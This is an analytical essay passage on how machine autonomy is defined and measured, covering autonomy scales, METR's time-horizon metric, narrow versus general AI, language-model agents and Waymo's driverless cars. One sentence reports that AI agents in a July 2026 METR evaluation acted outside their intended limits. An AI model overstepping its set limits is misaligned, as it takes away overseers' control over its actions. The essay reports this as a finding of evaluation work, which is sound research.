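Many researchers place machines on a scale of autonomy rather than classing them as simply autonomous or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* describes it as running from an agent that only does what its operator requires to one that makes all the decisions. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses a later version by Parasuraman and colleagues.

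At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the person still decides, but the machine offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At levels 7 to 9 the machine acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides this is necessary at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts alone.

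For unattended operation, the most important step on this scale is from 5 to 6. If everyone leaves, a machine at level 5 stops at its next decision, while one at level 6 continues. The two can look almost identical when an attentive person is at the screen.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it, and rate each stage separately. The delivery robot might rate 10 for gathering camera images all day, but 4 or lower for choosing what to do when a skip blocks the pavement and someone in the office has to pick a way round.

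*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) presents another ten-level scale specifically for robots, based on whether the person, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. The delivery robot fits "shared control with robot initiative", in which the robot does the whole task but can prompt a person when it has difficulty. The next level up is "executive control", in which a person gives the robot a general goal and the robot does the rest. The metro train, with staff watching from a control room, fits the level above that, "supervisory control", which is just below full autonomy. The order is a little odd, because a robot that somebody watches continuously ranks above one that somebody sends off with a destination. The scale describes who does the work, but gives little indication of how much attention people have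 to pay.

The scale most people have met is SAE International's six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. In a popular summary that Sifakis reproduces, a level 1 car assists with something like cruise control, and a level 2 car manages both speed and steering under certain conditions. At level 3 the car monitors the road while the system is on, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the car drives itself without a driver on standby, but only in limited areas or special circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no human intervention. The summary gives a robotic taxi as its example of level 5, but a taxi that operates only in certain districts belongs at level 4.

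For unattended running, the most important step on SAE's scale is from level 3 to level 4, since a level 3 car with nobody in the driving seat has nobody to hand over to. The step from level 4 to level 5 widens the operating domain, and a level 4 car inside its domain may need no more help than a level 5 car would. SAE wrote the levels for road vehicles, but by loose analogy the metro train is at level 4, because it can run only on its own track. The delivery robot is arguably at level 4 too, if it can wait safely for an answer. SAE's scale would then rank the two equally, whereas Beer, Fisk and Rogers's scale ranks the train higher.

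The difficulty of a machine's job has little effect on its rating on any of the three scales. On the scale in the review of farm robots, an ordinary thermostat would score 10 for both deciding and acting, because it decides when to heat the room and does so without anyone's approval.

### Antsaklis's formula

Antsaklis, a control engineer at the University of Notre Dame, tries to include the difficulty of the job in his definition of autonomy. A system is autonomous only with respect to particular goals and uncertainties, and it must be able to achieve all of those goals under all of those uncertainties without external intervention. The uncertainties are whatever could vary and stop the system from reaching its goals. A car's cruise control has the goal of holding a steady speed, and its uncertainties include hills, gusts of wind and the age of the car. Antsaklis compares "autonomous" with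 "optimal", which means very little until someone specifies what is being optimised and under which constraints.

He then defines the level of autonomy, L, as a product:

L = M(G) × M(U)

M(G) measures the goals that the system achieves, and M(U) measures the uncertainties under which it achieves them. One system has more autonomy than another if it achieves the same goals under more uncertainty, or more goals under the same uncertainty. A sum would also satisfy both conditions, and Antsaklis does not derive the multiplication from anything deeper. But multiplying gives a machine that faces no uncertainty a score of zero however much it accomplishes, which is sensible because engineers could have programmed its whole run in advance.

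His own comparison of an airport train with a car resembles that of the metro with the delivery robot. Rails and barriers keep people out of the train's way, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the flow of passengers at stations. A car must handle traffic lights, sudden lane changes, pedestrians and weather that affects its sensors and brakes. On invented scales of 0 to 10, the metro might therefore score 2 for uncertainties and the robot 7. If their goals score 4 and 5 for complexity, the metro's level of autonomy is 8 and the robot's is 35.

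But Antsaklis wants the measure of goals to reflect their importance and number as well as their complexity, and he does not specify how to weigh these. If importance counts most, the metro might score 9 for its goals because it carries thousands of passengers, and the robot 2 because it delivers lunch. That gives the metro 18 and the robot 14, so the change in weighting alone puts the metro ahead.

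Uncertainty is just as hard to measure. Antsaklis proposes using entropy, a quantity from information theory that rises as outcomes become less predictable. Calculating it requires a probability for every possible outcome. Engineers can estimate how often a pedestrian steps off a kerb, but they have no probabilities for events that nobody has thought of, which matter most in Watson and Scheidt's definition of autonomy.

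Antsaklis also offers a version that replaces uncertainties with M(I), a measure of the interventions a system needs:

L = M(G) / M(I)

He converts one version into the other by assuming that M(I) × M(U) = 1, so a system that needs half as much help must be handling twice as much uncertainty. This assumption is reasonable for a single machine in a single place. When a driver takes over on steep hills, cruise control no longer has to handle them. A thermostat with sensors that detect when people are at home needs fewer adjustments than a simple one because it handles more uncertainty itself.

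The assumption can fail badly between different machines. The delivery robot requests help 27 times as often as the metro needs it, so if M(I) is 1 for the metro, it is 27 for the robot. With goals at 4 and 5 as before, the metro now scores 4 and the robot about 0.2, which reverses their earlier ranking at 8 and 35. The metro needs little help because its builders fenced off the track, so this version of the formula gives it a higher score for never meeting uncertainties.

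An appendix to the paper has a similar problem with the SAE levels. Antsaklis sets the goals at 10 for every level and spaces the uncertainties fairly evenly, then tries spacing the interventions evenly instead.

| SAE level | M(U) | L from uncertainties | M(I) | L from interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
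| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A level 4 car has either 80 or 5 per cent of full autonomy, depending on which quantity is evenly spaced across the levels. Antsaklis acknowledges that M(I) × M(U) no longer equals 1 in the second case. The order of the levels is the same in both cases, so the formula can rank systems that share the same goals, but the sizes of the gaps between levels mean almost nothing.

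### Sifakis's five systems

Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, compares five machines instead of giving a single number. All five sense their surroundings and act on them without a person in between.

| System | Surroundings | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room and a heater | Switches on or off at set temperatures |
| Train shuttle | The cars, their equipment and the passengers | Follows fixed safety rules and adjusts to load and comfort as it runs |
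| Chess robot | A board, the pieces and an opponent | Chooses among strategies to suit the position |
| Soccer robot | Players, a ball, goalposts and lines | Plans in real time, mixing attack and defence |
| Driverless car | Other vehicles, obstacles, signals and communication equipment | Plans among a changing number of others, whose goals may conflict with its own |

The tasks get harder down the table for several reasons. The thermostat receives a temperature that needs no interpretation, while the chess robot has to extract the position from a still image and the soccer robot from moving ones. The soccer robot's opponents also move while it computes its next action. Both games have clear, fixed rules, whereas Sifakis regards traffic rules as dynamic and hard to formalise. A driverless car also has to deal with an unpredictable number of other vehicles.

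Sifakis derives five functions from this comparison. Perception means interpreting ambiguous input, and reflection means building and updating a model of the surroundings. Goal management is choosing which goals to pursue in the present situation, and planning is working out how to achieve them. Self-adaptation means adjusting behaviour through learning and reasoning, including how the system chooses goals and makes plans. An autonomous agent uses at least one of the five. The thermostat uses none, so Sifakis classes it as automated but not autonomous. Antsaklis would give it a low score rather than exclude it.

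Sifakis considers whether the machine or a person performs each function, and a system becomes more autonomous as the machine takes over more of them. The resulting profile allows only some comparisons, and only between agents with identical goals. A delivery robot that plans its own detours is more autonomous than an otherwise identical one that asks a person for them. The metro train and the delivery robot have different goals, so the method does not rank them. Leaving them unranked is probably right, given how easily the other methods reversed their order.

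Sifakis's list ranks machines by how clever they need to be, which is almost the reverse of ranking them by how long they run unattended. A thermostat can work for years without attention, while the soccer robot only has to last for a 90-minute match.

### What METR's time horizon measures

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. This well-known measurement is given in hours, and readers can easily mistake it for the length of time a model runs unattended.

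METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for the rest. It then has the model attempt each task and fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b log t − a))

The constants a and b differ from model to model. The horizon is the value of t at which the probability is one half, which occurs when b log t equals a.

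This calculation does not include the time the model spends. METR says the horizon is not how long agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one working at four times human speed would finish 40 hours' worth of human work in ten hours. Repetitive work does not raise the figure either. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even though an agent working through them alone could run unattended for weeks.

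METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In March the leading figure was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The interval is wide partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

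The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 40-hour horizon could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

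METR's original tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. In Antsaklis's terms, the goals have grown while the uncertainties have stayed fairly small. The November update added more open-ended work, including designing new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Faisal also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google and OpenAI to calculate time horizons for real tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

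A model's horizon measures the length of the tasks it can complete successfully, but an agent can run unattended without succeeding. An agent that misunderstands its task on the first morning can still run for a month. A longer horizon may well encourage people to leave a model alone for longer, since a model that can handle a week's work needs help less often.

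## Whether a narrow system can be autonomous

Bekey's definition does not mention how many tasks a system can do, so a narrow system can be autonomous under it. Some writers nevertheless treat autonomy as something narrow systems lack. The disagreement is partly about the word "narrow", because the literature contains at least three tests for it, which can classify the same machine differently.

### Three tests of narrowness

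The simplest way to judge whether a system is narrow is to count its tasks. A narrow system performs one task or a few related ones, which is roughly how Shadbolt (2022) uses the term in *From So Simple a Beginning*. But the count depends on how finely the work is divided. A driverless car's work can be counted as one task, driving, or as several dozen, including merging, parking and giving way to ambulances.

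Another test is whether a system can transfer its skill to an unfamiliar domain. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, describe narrow AI as unable to move into unknown and uncertain environments outside its training. Shadbolt gives two examples. IBM's Deep Blue evaluated 100 to 200 million chess positions a second and beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but transferring that ability to another task turned out to be much harder. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, answering questions on a very wide range of subjects. IBM ended up with assistants for routine medical tasks rather than the physician it had seemed reasonable to expect, so knowing about many subjects is weak evidence that a system can do many jobs.

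The newest test comes from Kriuk (2026). *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* calls a system S narrow "with respect to a deployment context C" if, whenever a change in C requires S to behave differently, the necessary change in S comes from "a human acting on S from outside" and not from "S acting on itself from within". Suppose a city introduces a new kind of crossing signal. If engineers have to retrain a delivery robot to recognise it, the robot is narrow with respect to that city. If the robot works out the signal's meaning by watching pedestrians, it is not, even though it still only delivers parcels.

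Kriuk prefers the adaptation test because counting tasks works badly for language models. A model that translates, summarises and writes code does several tasks, and treating them all as the single domain of "language" would make the term "domain" too broad to be meaningful. Under the adaptation test, a system can be both very capable and very narrow.

The definition has some odd results. Because it covers "any change", a system that made even one necessary adjustment by itself would strictly not be narrow, although Kriuk later treats narrowness as a matter of degree. In surroundings that never change, every system meets the condition, including one that could adapt well if it had to. The definition also combines properties that others measure separately. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists autonomy, meaning the capacity to operate without external guidance, as one dimension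 of an AI agent, and learning and adaptation as another, so a machine could score high on autonomy and low on learning.

### The argument that narrow AI cannot run alone for long

Kriuk's test, combined with Bekey's definition, leads to an argument that narrow AI cannot be autonomous for long:

1. Over a long period, the world in which a system works changes.
2. A narrow system cannot adapt to those changes by itself.
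3. People therefore have to step in and adapt it.
4. The system is therefore not free of external control for an extended period.

Kriuk comes close to this conclusion when describing the life of a typical commercial system. An engineer trains and deploys a model, and its performance drifts until an alert goes off. Another engineer finds that the incoming data has changed, adjusts how the system processes it, then retrains and redeploys the model. To an outsider, the model seems to have been running by itself. In Kriuk's view, a model that needs five engineers to retrain it every quarter is only a partly automated pipeline, and calling their work "maintenance" makes the model look more independent than it is.

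The premise that the world changes holds for streets and markets but much less for places engineers have closed off. A metro train may run on almost the same track for twenty years. Kriuk accepts that a hand-tuned specialist is the right choice when a task is stationary. A defender of the argument could reply that the train's twenty years hardly count as extended if the measure is how fast the surroundings change.

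That reply does not help with the delivery robot, which met about 600 changes between requests for help while its engineers altered nothing in its software. Its designers had prepared it for most of those changes. The argument depends on changes they had not prepared it for, such as a new crossing signal. The frequency of such changes varies enormously, so a robot might go years without one in a quiet suburb but meet one every week in a city that keeps rebuilding its streets.

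Many narrow systems cannot adapt. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which scores autonomy and generality separately, puts fixed automation at its lowest level. Such a system scores at least 0.95 out of 1 for autonomy on scripted work but "fails minor drift", meaning that small changes make it fail. Lassiter and Bent describe a similar weakness in purely reactive agents, which link each situation directly to an action without an internal model of their surroundings and so can act only in situations that somebody anticipated.

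But some systems with very few tasks do adapt. Kriuk's own example is a program that solves partial differential equations, the kind that describe how heat spreads or fluids flow. It can do nothing else, so it is narrow by both the count of tasks and the transfer test. Yet it chooses its own step size and calculation grid, and nobody needs to adjust it within its speciality. Even so, a solver of this sort may need no tuning for one class of equations and fail completely on another.

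Kriuk's definition of "narrow" would make the premise true, because a system that adapted itself would not count as narrow. But the conclusion would then mean little more than that systems which depend on people to adapt them depend on people. Readers who take "narrow AI" to mean AI that does few tasks would also think the argument supports a far stronger claim than it does.

The inference from "it cannot adapt" to "people must step in" is the weakest part of the argument. People have to step in only if they want the system to keep working well. If spammers change their wording and a spam filter starts deleting genuine invoices, it will keep deleting them every night until someone notices. Bekey's definition doesn't require success, so a system that is no longer useful can still be operating without external control. The premises support only the conclusion that a system that cannot adapt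 will either need people or get worse once the world has changed enough. For anyone worried about harm, the systems that get worse unnoticed matter more than those that engineers retrain on time.

Even when people step in, they may do so between runs. If an update ends one autonomous run and begins another, a model that the five engineers retrain every quarter has four runs a year. Kriuk is right that it would not last the year without the engineers. But for most of each quarter nobody is directing it, and a mistake it makes in the second week could continue until the twelfth. So the final step holds only when people adjust the system often enough to interrupt the period for which someone claims autonomy.

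Kriuk's measure of adaptivity shows the same gap between needing people to set a system up and needing them to run it. The adaptivity index, α, is:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose before the system can take on a new task, h_max is the same number for a specialist system that people tune entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of that specialist's. A system that needs 5 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 95 per cent as well, scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A pump controller for which an engineer chooses all 50 settings on installation day would score zero, however well it works, even though it might then run for ten years without anyone touching it. The index measures how much work people must do to move a system to a new task, so it is a poor guide to how long the system can be left alone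 in its current one.

The argument therefore fails as a general claim about narrow AI, but it identifies a real limit. A system that performs few tasks and cannot adjust itself will have trouble staying useful while unattended if its surroundings keep changing in unforeseen ways.

### Tools and agents

McLean and colleagues contrast narrow and general AI more sharply. They write that people have typically used narrow systems as tools to support what they do, whereas a general AI "would be an autonomous agent" that could learn without supervision. They make this contrast in the introduction to their review of 16 articles on the risks of general AI, mainly to separate general AI from the AI already in use.

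The contrast compares how people have used narrow AI so far with what general AI would be able to do. The fact that people have used narrow systems as tools is no evidence that these systems cannot work alone. McLean and colleagues include Tesla's and Uber's self-driving vehicles among their examples of narrow AI. Such a vehicle might count as a tool while a person sits ready at the wheel, but that description is harder to defend when the driver's seat is empty.

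The articles they reviewed make the distinction even less clear. One, a survey of public attitudes to general AI, covers applications such as autonomous vehicles and smart homes, so self-driving cars appear in the review both as existing narrow AI and as a possible use of general AI. Another discusses an "oracle", a general AI that its owners confine to answering questions so that it cannot act. An oracle would be a tool in the ordinary sense, despite being able to reason about almost anything. Whether a system is a tool or an agent thus seems to depend at least partly on how people set it up.

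The case for linking generality to autonomy is much stronger for open-ended work than for work with a clear boundary. A program that runs a small office but can only schedule meetings has to hand over to a person whenever a supplier disputes an invoice or the heating fails. A more general program could handle more of these problems itself, so it would go longer without help. A driverless taxi has a more limited job, so it can drive all night without being able to deal with invoices.

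### Generality and autonomy on separate scales

If a narrow system can be an agent and a general one can be a tool, it makes sense to measure generality and autonomy separately. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, was an influential early attempt. It ranks AI by performance, from "emerging" through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman" (better than every person), and applies each rank to both narrow and general systems. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, counts as superhuman narrow AI. The language models of September 2023 counted only as emerging general AI, because they were competent at some tasks but not at most.

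This framework has a separate scale for autonomy, on which AI acts as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or a fully autonomous agent. It treats autonomy as a matter of how people and a system interact, and a system does not need autonomy to count as general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining general AI, credits the framework with being explicit about this.

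Morris and colleagues do, however, call the two scales correlated, and say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy. In their table, full autonomy probably becomes available only with general AI that outperforms 99 per cent of skilled adults on most tasks. Yet they say that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably be narrow AI, at one of their two highest levels of performance. Such a car would need no human driver, which looks like full autonomy without generality.

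This is most likely because they had different kinds of work in mind. Their example of a fully autonomous agent is a personal assistant, whose owner might request anything from a birthday present to a tax return. It is much easier to set limits on the car's work. They also suggest that high autonomy may work well only if a system knows when to ask for help and can model what people are thinking. That seems right for the assistant, and partly right for a car that has to decide whether a man at the kerb is about to step out.

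*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy and generality. Waymo's driverless car scores 4 for autonomy because it can drive by itself in certain circumstances, and 2 for generality because it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot that answered only when a person wrote to it, scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to software tools, scores 3 for both. The car is the most autonomous of the four, but it is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

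A simple grid with two of these systems in it shows that all four combinations are possible:

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A few related tasks** | A grammar checker, which suggests corrections for a writer to accept | Waymo's driverless car, which drives itself within its operating domain |
| **Many kinds of task** | ChatGPT-3.5, which waits for a person after every answer | A language-model agent that works through a long job with software tools |

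One autonomous narrow system is enough to refute the claim that narrow AI cannot be autonomous, and the driverless car is a good candidate. Four hand-picked examples can't show how often the two properties go together, though, and the properties may well be correlated across AI as a whole.

Level 4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale requires a system to perform "all tasks" independently in certain circumstances, which in practice means all the tasks of its own job. A system with a small job has fewer tasks to perform independently, so it may reach level 4 too easily. A 4 for a car and a 4 for a personal assistant would represent very different achievements, which makes scores hard to compare across systems. This does not affect whether the car can run without external control, because the 2008 definition also allows autonomy in only some areas of operation.

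A second complication is that an autonomous system needs less generality when its operating domain is restricted. Engineers can prepare a car for most of what it will meet in a few well-mapped districts. A car that had to drive on every road in every kind of weather would eventually meet a handwritten sign about a collapsed bridge, and understanding that sign takes more than driving skill. Generality and autonomy therefore probably vary quite independently when the surroundings have firm limits, and less so as those limits widen.

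Nobody has a precise way to place systems on the generality scale either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the framework by Morris and colleagues, finds that existing tests cover only part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a taxonomy of the abilities a general AI would need to match. Until tests exist for all of them, assigning a system to a cell in the grid is a rough judgement.

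### Language-model agents

The hardest system to classify is the language-model agent, a program in which a general-purpose language model plans and takes actions with software tools. Lassiter and Bent quote two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic as systems in which models direct their own processes and use of tools. Both definitions are mainly about who is in control, and neither sets a minimum length of time or range of tasks.

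By late 2026, the best of these agents could finish some tasks that take a person about a working week, but they did best on tasks where a computer could check the result. Newsroom America attributes this partly to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts and so works best when success is easy to confirm. In METR's tests, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar shortfall on tasks that the research organisation Epoch AI took from its own staff's work. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability.

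If narrowness means doing few tasks, these agents are clearly not narrow, because the same model can debug a program, summarise a contract and plan a trip. On the evidence from METR and Epoch, the agents are not fully general either.

The transfer test is less conclusive. Deep Blue could only play chess, while a language model can work on both law and thermodynamics without anyone rebuilding it. But the model has trained on a large share of everything people have written, so it is hard to know which domains are unfamiliar to it. The weak results on judgement also suggest that skill at work people can check quickly carries over only partly to work they cannot.

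Kriuk classes most such models as narrow on the adaptation test, because people do the adapting. They write the prompts, retrain the model on new examples and decide which documents it can search. Kriuk argues that calling this work "prompting" instead of "training" doesn't change who does it. This argument is convincing for a chatbot but less so for an agent. An agent whose program crashes may read the error message, look up the documentation and try another method without a person's help. Kriuk also accepts in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to information it encounters during a task, as one way for an adaptive system to reconfigure itself. An agent can therefore adapt by itself when a website changes its layout halfway through a job, but still depend on people when its instructions are wrong or its knowledge is a year out of date.

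The same agent is therefore "not narrow", "partly narrow" or "mostly narrow", depending on the test. Someone who used the adaptation test and accepted the incompatibility argument would conclude that the agent cannot be autonomous for long. The argument would not apply if they counted tasks instead, because the agent would not be narrow by that test. The choice of test does not change how the agent behaves or how many hours it runs before anyone checks on it.

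How long a model can run without external control depends heavily on the software around it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. In a chat window, a model stops after each answer. If a program keeps feeding the results of the model's actions back to it, the model can continue for as long as its owner pays for the computing. This greatly increases its autonomy while hardly changing the range of things it can do.

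A person at the screen may not be in control of the system. Lassiter and Bent cite research from 2026 in which users were unsure what their agents could do and what their own role was, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to give instructions because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response. The limits that developers set can also fail. METR (2026) found that agents in a July 2026 evaluation had acted outside their intended limits.

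## Systems in use today, tested against the definition

Several narrow systems already work for hours, months or years with nobody directing each action. They include robotaxis, a Mars rover, ocean gliders, implanted defibrillators, programs that trade shares, programs that rank social media posts, and at least one weapon. Whether each meets Bekey's definition depends on whether it is narrow, whether its surroundings are real and changing, who can direct it after activation and how often they do, and how long it runs.

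### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars are narrow because they only drive, and city streets are among the most changeable surroundings. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, and each week they gave over 400,000 rides and covered more than four million miles. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports more than half a million rides a week by November.

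Riders choose the destinations, as they would in an ordinary taxi, but they do not control the driving. Waymo's remote staff are a harder case. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how such staff work, and his office published several of the replies in one file, which begins with those of a truck company (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). In its reply, Waymo writes that its agents do not watch the cars. A car contacts them when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and an agent from a common pool usually answers within seconds. The requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control while it waits and can reject the advice, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers.

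Waymo also writes that nobody can drive its cars remotely. The nearest thing is a tool that lets an agent prompt a car stopped in a lane of a high-speed road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla's remote operators, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office that resulted from his questions.

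The most useful number for judging autonomy is how often the cars request help, and all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve most of them without help. That is a fair point, but Markey had also asked what share of requests ended with a person changing the car's plan, and Waymo didn't disclose that either.

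Waymo has too few agents to supervise every car continuously, but its staffing figures don't show that requests to those agents are rare. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars in the February fleet. Together they work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 rides. The true figure must be lower, because agents also deal with collisions, towing and the police. But if a typical request takes 30 seconds, the upper limit of 1.8 minutes still leaves time for an average of three and a half requests per ride.

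During a power cut in San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes one asked a person to confirm its choice first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that these requests spiked and formed a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and ask for help when unsure. He saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software and called the episode an "operational management failure".

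Waymo then directed its fleet to pull over and park. The company can change the behavior of every car in a city at once, which is external control on the strict reading, whether or not any agent can steer a car. Afterwards Waymo began sending the cars more information about outages so that they would cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". This should lengthen the time between requests, though some of the gain may come from letting the cars proceed at lower confidence.

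Remote advice can also make a car drive worse. Markey's report describes an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that examines transport accidents, into a Waymo that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. It was able to reject bad advice but did not do so here, presumably because it had requested help with something it could not assess itself.

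Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo could count as dropping from SAE level 4 to level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests remote help. At level 2, a person normally supervises the driving throughout, whereas Waymo's agents answer one question while the car continues to monitor the road, as Waymo (2024) emphasised. Still, in the school bus case, a person's answer determined the key decision. It seems more accurate to say that the car lacked autonomy in that one decision than that its whole level changed.

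People at the scene can also take control. During the response to a shooting, a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo. He or she then needed nearly a minute, while talking to the company, to disengage the system and drive the car away. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the whole episode took under three minutes.

#### The safety record

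By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95 per cent.

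Waymo's crash count comes from reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. Waymo weights that rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises it to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. The second adjustment uses a national estimate that may not fit these cities, but without it the human rate falls to about 2.6 and the reduction is still about 74 per cent.

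Other choices are harder to check. The average human driver includes people who are drunk or exhausted, so the comparison does not show that the cars beat a careful driver. The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as two other cars colliding while swerving around a stopped one. The cars have not yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. The human rate covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways.

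Waymo produced the comparison and has an obvious interest in the result, although it publishes the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provided an outside check for an earlier period by studying about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, keeping only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a reduction of 68 per cent for all such crashes and 81 per cent for those with injuries. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35 per cent, and in Austin the cars did 4 per cent worse, on a small sample.

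The two injury figures are almost the same even though the researchers sorted the crashes differently, which is good reason to believe the effect is real and large. But the studies are not fully independent, since both use companies' crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplies.

#### Freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways, saying the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such pause of the year. The first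 came in May and was followed by a recall over cars driving past ramp-closure signs, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Two more recalls followed, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the documents for one recall list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The interim remedy is to stop the cars from using freeways. The other recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November.

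This is consistent with the crash figures, which could not have revealed the problem because nobody crashed and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The episode suggests that the cars are narrow by Kriuk's adaptation test. Road crews move cones every night, but the cars did not learn from one closure how to treat the next, and the fault came back after engineers tried to correct it.

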